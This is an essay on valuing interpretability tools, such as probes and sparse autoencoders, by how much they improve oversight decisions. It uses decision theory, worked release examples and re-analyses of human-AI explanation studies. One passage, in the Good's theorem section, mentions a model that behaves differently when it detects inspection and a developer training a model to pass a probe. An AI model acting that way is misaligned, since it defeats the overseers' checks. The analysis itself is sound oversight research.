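# Measuring the Decision Value of Interpretability Tools for Human Oversight

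## What makes information valuable to an overseer

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model. A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. A person who reads the weights directly learns almost nothing about how the model will behave. Interpretability tools turn parts of this computation into something people can use, such as a score, a list of labels or a sentence.

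People often build interpretability tools to support human oversight. Someone at an AI company, an outside evaluator or a government agency has to decide whether to release a model, withhold it, investigate it further or override one of its outputs, while unsure what the model is like. Such a choice is an oversight decision. A tool can reveal a great deal about a model without changing any oversight decision, so the amount it reveals is a poor guide to how useful it is.

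In decision theory, the value of information measures how much information improves a decision. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), a theoretical paper on decision making, traces the idea back to the statistician David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how much each reduces expected loss. Dennis Lindley then measured experiments with Claude Shannon's mutual information, and Morris DeGroot showed that Shannon's measure belongs to a large family of measures, one for each way of counting losses. The difference between Blackwell's approach and Lindley's matters a good deal when choosing an interpretability tool.

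### What the tools give an overseer

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as deception, and it gives the overseer a score. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or other models write a short label for each feature, and the overseer sees the labels of those active on a given text. Attribution methods estimate how much each input word or internal component contributed to an output. Some newer tools describe activations to the overseer in ordinary language. All of these are white-box tools, meaning they read or change the model's activations or weights, whereas black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs.

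To learn how often a tool is right, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. They therefore make model organisms, which are models trained to have a specific flaw, such as a hidden objective, and compare what detection methods find with that flaw.

### The parts of an oversight decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe any decision task with four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a utility function and a prior. Exactly one state is true, but the decision-maker does not know which. The utility function assigns a number to each action-state pair, and the prior gives each state a probability before any evidence comes in. In their running example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. The state is whether the disease is present, and the utility is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient,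 and a fixed value in between for no biopsy.

A signal is anything the decision-maker observes before acting, such as an SAE's feature labels, a benchmark score, or a conversation with the model. How informative a signal is depends on how often each reading occurs when each state is true.

Guo and colleagues put a small model audit into this form. They trained one model on a set of online comments that included toxic ones and another on comments without them. The state is which training set a model had, the action is a guess, and the utility is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. A case fits the framework only if the true state can be determined and the decision-maker is uncertain about it when choosing. The audit easily meets both conditions. A real release decision meets the second but may not fully meet the first, because it may take months of use to learn whether a model was safe to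 release, and some flaws may never be discovered.

The utilities are also hard to specify, because people who agree on every fact about a model can disagree about how bad a harmful release would be compared with a needless delay. Guo and colleagues allow for this by letting an analyst evaluate a signal over a class of utility functions when no single one is known.

### The value of a signal

An overseer with no signal can do no better than take the single action with the highest expected utility under the prior. An overseer with a signal can choose a different action for each reading. The value of information is the difference between the two expected utilities:

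V = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ] − max over a of E( u(a, s) )

Here s is the state, a the action, u the utility and v the reading. The inner expectation averages over states, using their probabilities given the reading. The outer expectation averages over readings, weighting each by how often it occurs. V is a best-case value because the formula assumes an ideal decision-maker, who knows all the probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and always takes the best action.

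If the signal always reveals the state, the overseer picks the best action for each state, and V becomes the value of perfect information:

E[ max over a of u(a, s) ] − max over a of E( u(a, s) )

In *Information Value Theory*, Howard (1966) imagines buying perfect information from a clairvoyant. He uses this to show that nobody should pay more for an experiment than they would pay for clairvoyance about the same uncertainty. The value of perfect information is therefore an upper limit on the value of the imperfect information that real tools supply, and an overseer can often work out that limit before anyone builds a tool.

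*Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, Washburn's essay on how armed forces should value information, gives a military example of this calculation. Planners had to choose a plan of air strikes before knowing the weather. They scored each outcome as the value of targets destroyed minus the value of aircraft lost. Without a forecast, the best plan had an expected score of 119.4. With an imperfect forecast and a plan matched to each possible forecast, the expected score was 139.7, so the forecast was worth the difference, 20.3.

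V is never negative for an ideal decision-maker if the signal is free. If a* is the best action under the prior, the overseer can still take it after any reading, so the best action given that reading has at least as much expected utility as a*. This remains true when averaged over all readings. The average for the best actions is the expected utility of deciding with the signal. The average for a* is its expected utility under the prior, because the beliefs that follow the various readings average back to the prior. The informed overseer therefore does at least as well in expectation as one who acts on the prior alone. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, proved a version of this in a note published long after his death, and the statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967.

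The result depends on assumptions that can fail in oversight. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the unrestricted claim and attributes the problem to the proof's presuppositions. One is that looking does not change what the decision depends on. A model that behaves differently when it detects an inspection violates this condition, as does a developer who learns what a probe measures and trains the model to pass it. Another is that the overseer has definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as an overseer who will say only that the chance of a flaw is between 2% and 20%. The proof also assumes that the overseer does not misread the signal, which real people can do.

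The same proof shows that a signal is worth nothing if a* is still the best action after every possible reading. Both sides are then equal and V is zero, however much the overseer has learned. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give a two-action case in which the better action switches when the probability of some state passes 0.5. News that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth a lot because it changes the action, but a move from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing because the better action stays the same.

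*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) covers nondestructive evaluation, the inspection of structures for hidden damage. In one case it describes, doing nothing was the cheapest action over a range of alarm thresholds whatever the inspection showed, so the inspection could not change the decision. An overseer can be in the same position for institutional reasons. Washburn points out that information has no value to someone without the power to act on it. In the formula, if release is the only available action, there is nothing to maximise over, so V is zero for any signal.

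### Two tools and one release decision

Suppose 10% of the models an overseer reviews are bad. Withholding a good model incurs a loss of 1, releasing a bad one incurs a loss of 20, and correct choices incur no loss. Tool A flags 80% of bad models and clears 90% of good ones. Tool B flags 99% of bad models but clears only 30% of good ones.

An overseer must release or withhold each of 1,000 models, 100 of them bad and 900 good. Releasing a bad model incurs a loss of 20, and withholding a good one incurs a loss of 1. With no tool, the total loss is 100 × 20 = 2,000 if the overseer releases every model and 900 if the overseer withholds every model. The overseer therefore withholds them all, at an average loss of 0.9 per model. A perfect tool would reduce that loss to zero, so perfect information is worth 0.9 per model.

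Tool A flags 80 bad models and 90 good ones, and clears 20 bad and 810 good. A cleared model therefore has a 20 in 830 chance of being bad, or 2.4%. Releasing a model has the lower expected loss when that chance is below 1 in 21, about 4.8%, where the expected harm from releasing it (20 times the chance that it is bad) equals the expected waste from withholding it (the chance that it is good). So the overseer releases the cleared models and withholds the flagged ones. The loss is 90 for the good models withheld and 20 × 20 = 400 for the bad ones released, or 490 in all. Tool A reduces the loss by 410, or 0.41 per model.

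Tool B flags 99 of the bad models and 630 of the good ones, and clears 1 bad and 270 good. Releasing the cleared models is again the right choice. The loss is 630 from the flagged good models plus 20 from the cleared bad one, or 650, so tool B is worth 0.25.

At these stakes, an overseer with no tool already withholds every bad model, so the two tools are valuable because they make it safe to release some good ones. Tool A clears three times as many good models as the other tool.

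Now suppose releasing a bad model causes a loss of 100. The unaided overseer still withholds everything and loses 0.9 per model. Releasing a model now has the lower expected loss only if the chance that it is bad is below 1 in 101, just under 1%. After an all-clear from tool A, that chance is 2.4%, so releasing the 830 models it clears would lose 2,000, while withholding them loses 810. The overseer therefore withholds everything whatever tool A's result, and tool A is worth 0. After an all-clear from tool B, the chance is 1 in 271, or 0.4%. Releasing the 271 models it clears loses 100 but avoids a loss of 270, so tool B is worth 0.17 per model.

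The table gives the values per model as the cost of a bad release changes.

| Cost of releasing a bad model | Best choice with no tool | Perfect information | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | release | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 20 | withhold | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 30 | withhold | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 100 | withhold | 0.90 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 300 | withhold | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the two tools reverses at a cost of about 28. At a cost of 5, tool B is useless because it flags so many good models that even a flagged model is still worth releasing, which is the opposite of the reason tool A fails at 100. At 300, neither tool's all-clear is reassuring enough to act on. Perfect information is worth 0.90 at that cost, so the overseer would benefit greatly from a better tool, even though neither of these helps.

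A tool's value also depends on what the overseer already has, so the values of two tools do not simply add up. Suppose that, for any given kind of model, the two tools err independently. At a cost of 20, an overseer with both should release every model except those that both tools flag, and the pair is worth 0.42. Tool B, worth 0.25 alone, adds only 0.01 to tool A. At a cost of 100, the overseer should release only the models that both tools clear, and the pair is worth 0.22. Tool A, worthless alone, adds 0.05 to tool B. Howard also found that values did not add up in a problem about a company bidding for a contract. Knowing its own costs in advance was worth 1/96 to the company, knowing the lowest rival bid 27/96, and knowing both 29/96.

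All these calculations treat the error rates as known. For interpretability tools, the rates usually come from model organisms, which may differ from the models an overseer faces in ways that change the rates. In the review of nondestructive evaluation, engineers who took a detector's error rates from one experimental design and ignored how that design had shaped them could choose the wrong action, and the cost they expected came out too high in one case and too low in another. In the release example, if tool A caught 60% of bad models instead of 80%, its value at a cost of 20 would fall from 0.41 to 0.01.

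### Why bits do not rank tools

The usual way to measure how much a signal reveals takes no account of costs. Shannon's entropy measures uncertainty about the state. With probability p for each state it is

H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p

in bits, or in nats if the logarithm is natural. For a model with a 10% chance of being bad, the entropy is 0.469 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces it:

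I(S; V) = H(S) − H(S | V)

where V now stands for the signal itself, and H(S | V) is the entropy that remains after a reading, averaged over readings. With tool A, 0.306 bits remain, so tool A carries about 0.163 bits. With tool B, 0.427 remain, so tool B carries about 0.042. By this measure tool A is nearly four times as informative, whatever a bad release costs. Yet at a cost of 100 tool A is worth nothing and tool B is worth 0.17.

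Bits are a poor measure of information's value partly because they don't account for its relevance to the decision. Washburn imagines a commander deciding whether to fire at a tank that has a 0.9 probability of being hostile and a serial number equally likely to be odd or even. Learning whose tank it is would yield 0.469 bits, while learning whether the serial number is odd would yield a full bit but wouldn't help the commander decide. An interpretability tool can fail in the same way, by recovering many true facts about a model that have no bearing on whether to release it.

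Relevance cannot be the whole explanation, because tools A and B both report on exactly what the overseer needs to know. Entropy also depends only on probabilities, not on consequences. Howard illustrated this with two equally probable events, losing all one's assets on the stock market and having whale steak for supper. In Shannon's theory, news of either carries the same information. Howard concluded that a theory of probabilities without consequences could never measure how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker.

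*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a sharper example, adapted here to repairs. A system is sound with probability 3/8, has fault 1 with probability 3/8, and has fault 2 with probability 1/4. The overseer can apply one of two repairs, each of which earns 1 if the fault it fixes is present and nothing otherwise. One available signal carries 0.31 bits about the system's condition and the other carries 0.66. The best policy earns 1/2 on average with the 0.31-bit signal, but only 3/8 with the 0.66-bit signal. The overseer would also average 3/8 by ignoring both signals and always repairing fault 1, so the 0.66-bit signal adds nothing to the overseer's average earnings. It mostly reveals whether the system is sound, and when the system is sound the choice of repair makes no difference.

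A signal can become more useful to a decision-maker while carrying less information, and this does not require a carefully constructed example. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) examines a simple decision made through a noisy channel and finds that small changes to the noise can raise expected utility while lowering mutual information.

A signal's value equals its information in bits for one kind of decision. Suppose that the overseer, instead of releasing or withholding, reports a probability for each state and receives as utility the logarithm of the probability placed on the true state. This is a proper scoring rule because reporting one's honest belief maximises the expected score. An honest forecaster's expected score is −H(S) without the signal and −H(S | V) with it, so the gain is H(S) − H(S | V), the mutual information. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications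 of Proper Scoring Rules*, derive this identity as a special case of a general construction, and *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) states it as a proposition about the value of information. Under this scoring rule, tool A is worth 0.163 and tool B is worth 0.042.

The general construction explains why the result differs for the release decision. Dawid and Musio show that virtually any decision problem gives rise to a proper scoring rule and to its own entropy, which is the expected loss that remains when the decision-maker acts as well as current beliefs allow. Frankel and Kamenica use the term "cost of uncertainty" for a closely related quantity, the value that perfect information would have at a given belief. A signal's value is the average amount by which it lowers this quantity.

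For the release decision with a cost of 20, this quantity has a simple graph. Let p be the probability that the model is bad. Up to p = 1/21, the overseer releases and expects to lose 20p. Above that, the overseer withholds and expects to lose 1 − p. The graph is a triangle with straight sides and its peak at the cutoff. Because the sides are straight, a signal that only moves the overseer's belief within one side leaves the average expected loss unchanged, so it has no value. With a cost of 100, the peak is at 1/101. Tool A moves the overseer's belief from 10% to either 2.4% or 47%, both on the withholding side, so it has no value for that decision. Shannon entropy is curved everywhere, so any signal that changes the overseer's belief provides some bits of information. Mutual information limits how accurately anyone can guess the state, but it doesn't measure whether a better guess would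 change what the overseer does.

### When one tool is better for every decision

Sometimes an overseer can rank two signals without knowing the utility function or the prior. Signal Y is a garbling of signal X if someone can produce Y by randomly scrambling the readings of X in a way that does not depend on the state. An overseer who has X never has a reason to prefer Y, since they could scramble X themselves and then decide as if they had Y. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse. In the form that Rauh and colleagues give, X is at least as valuable as Y for every utility function and every prior if and only if Y is a garbling of X. So if Y is not a garbling of X, Y is the better signal for at least one decision.

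Neither of the two release tools is a garbling of the other. To imitate tool B, an overseer with tool A must flag 70% of good models, which means turning two thirds of tool A's all-clears into flags at random. This flags 93% of bad models, compared with tool B's 99%. To imitate tool A, an overseer with tool B must flag only 10% of good models, and can do so by keeping one flag in seven at random. This flags 14% of bad models, compared with tool A's 80%. The tools' order in the table therefore had to change at some point, and no single number, in bits or any other unit, could rank them for every overseer.

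With only two states, the same test can be done graphically. A yes-or-no tool has a true positive rate, the share of bad cases it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of good cases it flags. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains that these two rates determine the other two, the shares of bad and good cases left unflagged. It also explains that a tool with a numerical score traces out a curve of such pairs, called the ROC curve, as its threshold varies. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) proves that in the two-state case, a signal is better in Blackwell's sense if its best achievable curve is nowhere below the other signal's. The curves for tools A and B cross when filled in by random scrambling, so this test ranks neither tool above the other.

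Tools A and B could be the same probe with two thresholds, a high one that flags only high scores and a low one that flags all but the very lowest. The probe's score is then better than either tool in Blackwell's sense, because each flag is a garbling of the score. An overseer who sees the score can apply the high threshold when a bad release carries a loss of 20 and the low one when the loss is 100, gaining 0.41 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. A developer who fixes the threshold in advance and passes on only the flag has decided the stakes for the overseer, perhaps without noticing.

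The theorem also has a consequence that looks bad for interpretability. Guo and colleagues consider explanations computed from a model's input and prediction. Such an explanation is a garbling of the two, so it adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. The same reasoning applies to white-box tools, whose outputs are computed from activations and weights. An ideal overseer who had the weights and could draw every correct inference from them would gain nothing from a probe or an SAE.

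A human overseer can infer almost nothing from a file of several hundred billion weights unaided, so any value a tool has comes from the gap between what the weights determine and what people can work out. The size of that gap depends on the person and on what they can already do without the tool. This is why Guo and colleagues estimate two quantities in addition to best-case value. Complementary value is the part of best-case value that unaided decisions do not already capture, and behavioural value is the change in decision quality when real people get the signal.

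## Three measures of an explanation's value, and the experiments that used them

Guo and colleagues intended analysts to use their three measures in order of effort, starting with the easiest. An analyst can estimate best-case value from existing data, before recruiting anyone. Complementary value also requires a record of what people decide without the explanation, and behavioural value requires an experiment in which some people get the explanation and others do not. If an early measure is low, the analyst can skip the next one.

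### The three formulas

Suppose a person has to judge a case with a model's help, for example whether a hotel review is fake. X is the input, here the text of the review, Ŷ is the model's prediction, and Z is an explanation of that prediction. Let R(X) be the expected utility of an ideal decision-maker who sees X, and R(∅) the expected utility of one who sees nothing and takes the best single action under the prior. Then

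best-case value = R(X) − R(∅)

This measure is the value of information from the previous section, with the input as the signal. It does not include the explanation, because an ideal decision-maker who can see the input has no use for one (Proposition 1, below). R(X) is therefore the upper limit for anyone who has the input, the prediction and the explanation. The measure describes the decision problem, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is small, distinguishing between cases hardly improves decisions, and an analyst has little reason to expect much from any explanation.

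Guo and colleagues estimated the best-case value for the biopsy decision, using chest X-rays from hospital records and blood tests that showed which patients had heart trouble. With a utility of 0.5 for no biopsy, it was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of R(∅). To compare explanations, they split this value into R(Z) − R(∅), the part the explanation conveys by itself, and R(X) − R(Z), the part that remains in the input. LIME and SHAP, two of the explanations they tried, score how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Two others showed the physician a similar past case, with either the same predicted label or a different one. The past cases conveyed more by themselves than the scores did, but all four explanations conveyed far less than 0.12, so a physician would still have to get most of the information from the X-ray.

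The second measure takes account of what people already know. Let A be the decision a person makes without the explanation. Then

complementary value = R(A and X) − R(A)

The formula treats the person's decision as one more signal. R(A) is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the person's decisions, and R(A and X) is the score of one who also sees the input. The reasoning comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), which argues that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their decisions. In the release example, an overseer whose unaided verdicts were already as accurate as tool A would gain almost nothing from tool B at a cost of 20.

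The 2024 paper applied the idea to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes, then revised their answers after seeing an AI model's prediction. Of seven hand-labelled features of the videos, a flickering face would have added the most to people's unaided answers and the least to the AI's predictions, so people were missing a clue that the AI was using. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data and estimated that people's first answers held about 15% of the total information value available, and the AI's predictions about 65%. People's revised answers held only 30%, less than half as much as the AI's predictions they had just seen.

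Complementary value is zero for an overseer who gives the wrong verdict every time, because an ideal decision-maker could reverse each verdict and always be right. The measure counts information as captured if it is present in people's decisions, even when they use it badly. It can also count information as missing when people had it, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record their doubts. The 2025 paper found that each of five image models held at least 20% of the available information value beyond what radiologists' reports contained, but the researchers had first reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so anything else a radiologist wrote counted as missing.

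The third measure is an average treatment effect:

behavioural value = B(with Z) − B(without Z)

B is the average utility that real people achieve, and random assignment to the two groups lets an analyst attribute the difference to the explanation. Behavioural value can be negative, because an explanation can mislead people, whereas the other two measures cannot fall below zero. It can also exceed the best-case value when people without the explanation do worse than R(∅), the utility they would have achieved by taking the same best action every time, and the explanation improves their decisions.

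### Why an ideal decision-maker has no use for the explanation

Proposition 1 states that if Z is computed from X and Ŷ, then

R(X and Ŷ and Z) = R(X and Ŷ)

The proof is short. Once the input and the prediction are fixed, the explanation is fixed too, whichever state is true. The probability of seeing explanation z is therefore the same in every state:

P(z | x, ŷ, s) = P(z | x, ŷ)

By Bayes' rule, it follows that

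P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

The ideal decision-maker holds the same beliefs with or without the explanation, so the best action and its expected utility are the same. Guo and colleagues reach the same result through Blackwell's theorem. The argument also covers randomized explanations, provided the randomness is independent of the state. A corollary extends it to the model's prediction, which adds nothing if the decision-maker sees everything the model sees.

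Offering such an explanation therefore assumes that people fail to extract information they already have. Guo and colleagues describe two ways it can help them. Some people in effect perceive the input imprecisely, and may find a highlighted phrase easier to connect with the truth than a page of text. Others have sound beliefs but choose erratically, and they can compare the highlights with their own understanding of the case to judge whether the prediction is likely to be right. A person who has no idea how inputs or predictions relate to the truth has no grounds for judging the explanation, and can gain from it only if it contains direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

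### Estimating a ceiling from data

All the ideal scores depend on the probability of each state given each reading. When a signal has only a handful of possible readings, an analyst can estimate these probabilities by counting cases. Texts and images are harder because almost every one is unique. If 1,000 different reviews are each labelled "fake" or "genuine" by a coin toss, every review appears with exactly one label. An analyst who relies on the counts will conclude that an ideal reader knows the label for certain, and will put R(X) at 1 when the correct figure is 0.5.

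Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases. They split the data in half and sort the explanations into groups. Within each combination of explanation group and prediction, they then sort the inputs into smaller groups. They use one half of the data to estimate the probability of each state in each small group and choose the best action there, and the other half to test those actions. They repeat this with different numbers of groups and keep the highest-scoring version in which the scores on the two halves differ by less than a set tolerance, usually 0.01. With the coin-toss labels, any grouping fine enough to score well on the first half would do no better than chance on the second, so the tolerance would rule it out.

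Each small group of inputs belongs to one explanation group and one prediction, so knowing an input's group reveals both its explanation group and its prediction. This nesting keeps the explanation from looking more informative than the input, as Proposition 1 requires.

Grouping also discards differences within a group, so the estimated ceiling can be too low, and people who read the full text could in principle exceed it. For this reason, Guo and colleagues recommend giving participants the grouped signals. They could not do so in the two human studies they re-analysed because the participants had already read the original reviews.

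The 2025 paper instead trains one predictor of the state on people's decisions alone and another on those decisions plus the signal. It then takes the best action under each predictor and averages the difference in score. The paper proves a limit on how far the estimate can fall short. This limit depends on the predictor's calibration error, which is the gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. The estimated information value of the chest X-rays still varied with the choice of predictor. It was 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient boosting.

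Both papers also include a method for handling unknown stakes. When there are two possible states, an analyst can compare the value of two signals at every possible cutoff between two actions. If one signal's value is never lower than the other's, that signal is at least as good for every decision about those two states. One of the five chest X-ray models, VisionTransformer, passed this test against the other four.

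### Fake hotel reviews and the pull of the label

The larger effects in the re-analysis come from an experiment by Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by paid crowd workers, using a dataset with 800 of each. A simple classifier got 87% of the held-out reviews right. Lai and Tan gave each version of the task to 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. People with no help scored 51.1%, about the same as guessing. Highlighting the words the classifier weighted most heavily, without showing its prediction, improved accuracy only slightly.

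People who saw the classifier's verdict, with no explanation and no statement of its accuracy, scored 61.9%. The score rose to 69.7% when they also saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, and to 72.5% when they also saw a heatmap shading the ten most heavily weighted words. Guo and colleagues put the behavioural value of the explanations between 0.07 and 0.10.

The published accuracies show that there was room for improvement. Half of the reviews were fake, so an ideal decision-maker who saw only the verdict of a person with 61.9% accuracy would be right about 62% of the time. One who also saw the review would be right at least 87% of the time, since the classifier reached that accuracy from the text alone. The complementary value was therefore at least 0.25, and the best explanation captured well under half of it.

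The figure of 0.07 is for a heatmap that shaded ten words at random. The shading added no information about the review or the classifier's reasoning, but Lai and Tan found that it still made people follow the classifier more often. Telling people the classifier's accuracy also made them follow it more often, even when the stated accuracy was a false 50%.

A rough calculation suggests that the real heatmap worked in much the same way. People who saw it followed the classifier on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who followed it that often with no sense of when it was wrong would be right

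0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.71

of the time, because rejecting a verdict in a two-way choice is correct only when the verdict is wrong. The actual score was 72.5%. People with the random heatmap followed the classifier 73.4% of the time, which gives 67% on the same assumption, against an actual score of about 69%. Nearly all the accuracy in both groups can be explained by how often people went along with the classifier. In the group with the real heatmap, Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between how often people followed correct verdicts and how often they followed incorrect ones.

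The explanations had behavioural value because they improved people's decisions, but they did so by making people defer to a classifier that was far better at the task. Simply telling people that the classifier was 87% accurate helped slightly more, raising their score to 74.6%. Following every verdict would have scored 87%. An overseer who gains from a tool in this way does not get better at noticing when the tool is wrong.

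### Sentiment classification, where little was missing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that in earlier studies where explanations had helped, the AI alone usually outperformed the person and the AI working together. To remove the AI's advantage, they picked 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which the AI was 84% accurate, close to what people managed unaided, and asked participants whether each review was positive or negative. About 100 people took part in each condition. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence but no explanation, and everyone learned after each review whether they had been right.

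People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored 89% on the beer reviews, better than either the AI or unaided people. Those who also saw highlights of the words behind its answer scored 88%, which was not significantly different. Two more elaborate designs did no better. One also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure, and the other replaced the AI's highlights with phrases that one of the researchers had chosen. Guo and colleagues' re-analysis also put the behavioural values close to zero, and a later meta-analysis of human-AI studies repeated this null result on a much larger scale.

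The small average combines two opposing effects. On the beer reviews, highlights for the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were obvious to readers, who may have learned to rely on the AI less.

An analyst who calculated complementary value would not have expected much improvement here. People already score 89%, so they can improve by at most 0.11, compared with at least 0.25 in the fake-review task. Guo and colleagues report this pattern, and an analyst with a record of people's decisions could have seen it before running the explanation conditions.

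Two studies are a weak test, though, and another account fits them equally well. If explanations mainly make people agree with the AI, people's accuracy will rise when the AI is much better than they are and barely change when the two are about equal. The AI was much better than people in one experiment and about equal to them in the other. The experiments also differed in whether people saw the AI's confidence and got feedback.

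A third task in Bansal and colleagues' study, which the re-analysis left out, is evidence against a close link between room for improvement and actual improvement. Participants answered 20 logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test. In a pilot, unaided people got 67% right. In the main study, the AI's suggestions raised accuracy by about a fifth, but participants still got a good share of the questions wrong. The answers follow from the text of the questions, so an ideal reader would get them all. Yet explanations written by the researchers, some condensed from a preparation book, produced no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence. A high complementary value therefore shows only that there is room for improvement, although a low one is still a reason to expect little from an explanation.

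### Can complementary value pick the better model?

In their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues tested the measure directly with an experiment on house prices. They recruited 421 people in the United States and asked each to price 12 houses. Participants first guessed each price from six features of the house, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's estimate. The researchers rescaled two of the features, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, and named them "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so participants could see the numbers but had little idea what they meant.

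One model used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's inputs so that the two would be about equally accurate, and their average errors were 14.30% and 14.51%. The six-feature model could still add more to people's own guesses, with a complementary value of 4.61 percentage points of error, compared with 2.00 for the other model.

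The experiment also tested a new kind of explanation, called ILIV-SHAP. Ordinary SHAP divides a prediction among the features. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over all the orders in which they could be added. ILIV-SHAP uses the same procedure to divide a different quantity, the amount by which this particular prediction could improve on what people's decisions already contain. For a prediction v, that quantity is

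ILIV(v) = r(v and A) − r(A)

where r is the ideal decision-maker's expected score on cases where the model predicts v. To calculate it, the researchers first collected guesses from a separate group of people. Participants in this condition saw the usual SHAP figures in dollars, with highlights on the features that supplied a significant amount of information people had missed.

The table shows how far people's percentage error fell between their first and second guesses, in percentage points.

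| Model | Complementary value | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 2.00 | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Complementary value did not predict which model would help people more. Averaged over all explanation conditions, error fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature model and 5.96 with the four-feature model, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests). Without the highlights, the model with less complementary information helped slightly more. Only the highlighted condition supports the paper's summary that the model with more complementary information led to greater improvement.

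With the six-feature model, the highlights cut error by about one point more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). People do not seem to have simply deferred to the model, as they did in the fake-review study, because most people's revised guesses were about as far from the model's estimate with the highlights as without them. With the four-feature model, however, people who saw the highlights improved by about one point less than the others. Whether the highlights helped or hurt seems to have depended on how much the model could add to people's own judgment.

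The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest because the tests treat all 12 of a person's guesses as independent, and someone who ignores the model on one house will probably ignore it on the next. The researchers also built the information gap into the task by disguising two features, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

In every condition in the table, people improved by more than the complementary value, even though that value measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain. This can happen because, as described earlier, the formula assumes people's guesses have already been corrected for consistent errors. If someone always guesses 20% too high, an ideal decision-maker who knew this would correct the guesses, so the formula scores them as if they were corrected. The actual person makes no correction until the model's estimate pulls the guess down, and the complementary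 value doesn't count that improvement. A second look at each house may also have helped. Complementary value is therefore not an upper limit on how much a tool can improve real decisions.

The paper's appendix contains a second check, on public data from 1,088 people who gave their confidence in an answer before and after seeing an AI's advice. Complementary value and the reduction in squared error were 0.177 and 0.058 for judging art, 0.163 and 0.037 for detecting sarcasm, 0.115 and 0.014 for a task using census data, and 0.092 and 0.034 for one about cities. Complementary value ranked the top two tasks in the same order as the error reductions but reversed the bottom two. People captured 37% of the available value in the cities task and only 12% in the census task, so how well they used the advice mattered as much as how much value it contained.

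### An audit for toxic training data

The remaining test in the 2025 paper by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, the small audit for toxic training data from the previous section, is the closest to AI oversight. For each text in a test set, the researchers picked one of two models at random and had it write a continuation. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features, and asked another language model, Qwen3-14B, to describe each feature in a sentence or two after reading texts that activated it strongly. The explanation consisted of the descriptions of the one to five most important features.

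Qwen3-14B also served as the auditor, so no people took part. It read the text and its continuation, with or without the feature descriptions, and answered yes or no. The best-case value rose with the number of features up to three and then levelled off. The measured gain in Qwen3-14B's accuracy was much smaller, reaching only 0.04 with five features, or four more correct answers per hundred.

Proposition 1 does not rule out a best-case gain from the features, because it assumes that the input and the prediction determine the explanation, which is not true in the audit. There, the state is the identity of the model, and the features depend on that identity as well as on the text. Suppose both models continue a friendly comment with the same bland sentence, but a feature for insults is active only inside the model trained on toxic comments. An ideal auditor who saw only the comment and the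 continuation would consider the two models equally likely, but one who also saw the feature could identify the model. In the notation of the proof, P(z | x, ŷ, s) varies with s, so the step that made the explanation redundant fails.

The corollary about predictions fails for the same reason. It treats the model as fixed, and here the model is the thing in doubt. The random assignment also means that the input text alone carries no information about which model wrote the continuation. If X is only the text, R(X) equals R(∅), and the best-case value by Guo and colleagues' own formula is zero. Any genuine best-case gain in the audit has to come from the continuation and the features. The grouping procedure conceals the problem, because it sorts the texts inside groups of explanations and predictions. A text's group therefore carries information from all three, and the estimate labelled R(X)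 is really an estimate of R(X and Ŷ and Z). For an audit of this kind, that is the right ceiling to use, and the value of the tool itself is

R(X and Ŷ and Z) − R(X and Ŷ)

This argument holds only if the features came from whichever model wrote the continuation. If the researchers had always read them from the same model, the features would depend only on the text and could not help tell the two models apart. Best-case value rose when the number of features increased from one to three, which suggests that the features carried information about the model.

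Proposition 1 would apply again if the analyst counted the model's weights as part of the input, as in the previous section's case of an ideal overseer who can read them. So whether a white-box tool is redundant in this framework depends on what the analyst assumes the overseer can see.

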